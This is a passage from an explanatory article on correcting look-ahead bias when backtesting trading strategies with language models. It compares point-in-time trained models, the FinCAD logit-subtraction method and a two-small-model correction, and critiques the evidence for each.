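Twins are much weaker than the models people want to backtest. Kelly and colleagues argue that most of this weakness comes from scale, not from the date limit. Their PIT-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, scored 78.9% on everyday physical reasoning, close to the 80.0% of Google's Gemma-3-4B. But on easy science questions it scored 54.4%, compared with 81.8% for Gemma-3-4B, which is itself far behind the leading models of 2026.

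*DatedGPT* argues instead that small models are good enough to measure the bias, even if nobody would trade on them. That is true for the bias in small models, but a leading model has probably memorised many more outcomes, so its bias could be much larger. A twin is more useful for checking whether a strategy could have worked at all. If a weak model with no later knowledge makes money from old headlines, the headlines contained usable information, though a better model might still have succeeded where the weak one failed.

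A twin's training data can also include text from after its stated cutoff. He and colleagues warn that scanned documents sometimes carry the wrong date. They also used GPT-4.1 to screen their instruction examples for content from after 1999. Because it could have missed some, they kept only the examples it passed with the highest confidence.

They then asked each yearly version to complete sentences about American presidents and major events. No version gave a correct answer about anything after its cutoff, which is some evidence against large leaks. But the test would probably miss a small leak, such as a few misdated pages, because the models also gave wrong answers about events well before their cutoffs. Every version from 2015 to 2024 gave the wrong president for the 2008 election, despite years of coverage of Obama in its training data.

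### Subtracting the memory with FinCAD

Nobody can train a point-in-time twin of every model, so some researchers try to suppress recall in an existing one. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li and colleagues propose FinCAD, which estimates what a model would output from memory alone and subtracts that estimate from the model's logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities.

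1. Once per model, an optimiser looks for an instruction that brings out the model's memory. It tries different wordings and keeps the one with which the model most often recalls whether a share rose or fell after dates between 2005 and 2015.
2. On each trading date, the model completes the sentence "After [date], [share] stock went". Its confidence in "up" or "down" sets the strength of the correction, α.
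3. The model then runs on two prompts in parallel. One contains the share, the date and the market data. The other leaves out the data and adds the recall instruction.
4. For every token of the answer, FinCAD combines the two sets of logits:

adjusted logits = (1 + α) × logits with data − α × logits from memory

Suppose the logits with the data are 2 for "buy" and 1 for "sell", which gives "buy" a probability of 73%, and the logits from memory alone are 3 and 0. With α at 0.5, both adjusted logits are 1.5, and the probability of "buy" falls to 50%. With α at 1, the adjusted logits are 1 and 2, and the probability falls to 27%. Setting α too high therefore turns a remembered "buy" into a "sell" that the data does not support.

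The rule for the strength is

α = α_max × min(1, σ/σ_ref) × max(0, (H̄ − H)/Δ)

up to a fixed cap. H is the entropy of the up-or-down answer, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is undecided. H̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that entropy over twelve earlier dates for the same share, and α_max, σ_ref and Δ are scaling constants. The correction is strong only if the model is more certain than usual about this date. If its confidence hardly varies between dates, the rule treats it as a general opinion of the company and mostly leaves it alone.

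### What FinCAD changed

Li and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each trading one share at a time using price data. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into between 2010 and 2020, in thousands of dollars.

| Share | Buy and hold | Without FinCAD | With FinCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,379 | 1,089 | 237 |
| Microsoft | 654 | 652 | 255 |
| Apple | 1,106 | 982 | 806 |
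| Netflix | 4,075 | 2,572 | 1,491 |
| Amazon | 1,355 | 1,237 | 889 |

FinCAD reduced the final value by 45% on average for this model and by 19% for Phi-4. For Llama-3.1-8B the average rose by 26.5%, mainly because its Apple portfolio more than doubled. In 2025, after the cutoffs, FinCAD left Phi-4's trades unchanged and altered Qwen's results for only two of the five shares.

Returns could have fallen even if FinCAD removed no memory. These shares rose enormously, so anything that made the model hold less of them, even random noise, would have reduced its returns. Before any correction, Qwen already did worse than buy-and-hold on all five shares, so it wasn't visibly profiting from remembered turning points, though it may have remembered that the shares did well. Subtracting the logits of an irrelevant prompt at the same strength would show how much of the fall comes from disruption alone.

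The timing of the corrections is odd too. For four of the five models, α was highest in the early years and then declined. Phi-4's fell from 0.68 in 2010–2012 to 0.03 in 2019. But GPT-4o recalled market data from recent years best, so α may measure something other than memory.

The 2025 results are weak evidence that FinCAD is harmless, because α was mostly zero and so usually nothing was subtracted. A better check was to run the models with a fixed correction on general tests of reasoning and knowledge. Average accuracy changed by less than 2 points for three models and rose by 2.2 for Phi-4, but it fell by 4.3 for DeepSeek-7B, which lost 21 points on school mathematics.

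The strongest argument for FinCAD is that it made old backtests better at predicting how models would rank in later ones. Li and colleagues ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios on an S&P 500 fund in 2010–2020 and again in 2025. The average rank correlation between the two periods rose from 0.78 to 0.85 with FinCAD. It fell to 0.55 when they hid the ticker and to 0.48 when they told the models more firmly to ignore later events. But the improvement disappeared when they left out Qwen2.5-14B, and the comparison used only one fund, one later year and one run per model.

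### Correcting a large model with two small ones

FinCAD's memory prompt has a basic flaw, which is that it can also bring out knowledge that an investor would have had at the time. A model simulating 2015 should still know what happened in 2012. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, address this with two small models. They train one on the material to forget, such as text from after 2010, and the other on material to retain, such as text from before. The difference between the two corrects the large model:

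adjusted logits = large model + α × (retain model − forget model)

This is the same as multiplying the large model's probability for each token by (q/p)^α, where q is the retain model's probability and p the forget model's, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the small models agree, the large model's probabilities don't change. Suppose the large model gives 80% to the company that a buyer really acquired and 20% to another. The forget model gives them 90% and 10%, and the retain model gives them 30% and 70%. With α at 1, the products are 0.8 × 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.27 and 0.2 × 0.7/0.1 = 1.4, so after rescaling, the real target's probability drops to 16%. A second version of the method bans the tokens that the forget model favours most over the retain model.

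They tried this on Google's Gemma 3, correcting the 27-billion-parameter version with two copies of the 4-billion-parameter version. They chose 41 large mergers that the larger model remembered and the smaller one mostly didn't, and asked which companies each buyer might consider acquiring the following year. With both versions of the method, Gemma named the real target much less often. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.9% to 77.6% with the formula above and to 75.1% with the ban.

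The forget model was trained on the same deals used in the test, and forgetting a list of known deals is much easier than forgetting everything after a date. In another experiment, the method changed which airline shares Gemma recommended, but the researchers suppressed reports from 2014–2016 in favour of newer ones. A backtest would need to suppress the later information instead.

Merchant and Levy also point out that the small models have to format their answers like the large one. If one of them tends to produce a ticker where the large model writes a company name, the difference between the two small models is partly noise. The method's advantage is that it takes far less computing than training a large model again from scratch. Running two 4-billion-parameter models alongside a 27-billion one adds about 30% to the computing for each token.

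### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Neither method changes the large model's parameters, so the knowledge is still there. This wouldn't matter for a backtest if the corrected answers matched those of a model that never had the knowledge, but it is hard to tell whether they do. FinCAD can subtract only the memories that its prompt brings out, and Li and colleagues accept that some may remain. They also say that no ground truth exists for judging the correction on a particular date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that answers alone can't show whether a model has forgotten.

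Merchant and Levy give a partial answer by testing their method on a benchmark that includes a model retrained without the news articles to be forgotten. Their method came about as close to that model as earlier methods did, or closer. But they chose the correction strength that brought it closest to the retrained model. Backtesters can't do this unless they already have such a model, in which case they wouldn't need the correction.

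Point-in-time families could supply the missing ground truth. A tester could apply FinCAD or the two-model method to the 2024 version of PIT-4B, give it headlines from 2016, and see whether the corrected answers move towards those of the 2015 version. If they only become more random, the method is adding noise instead of removing hindsight. Failure on a model this small would make a correction hard to trust on any model, though success might not carry over to a larger model that remembers more.

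Researchers could use the same pair to test obfuscation. If the 2015 and 2024 versions disagree about the named headlines but agree about the masked ones, the mask has probably removed the influence of later knowledge. Researchers would also have to check that the masked answers still predict returns, because the two models would agree even if the mask had removed all the useful information.
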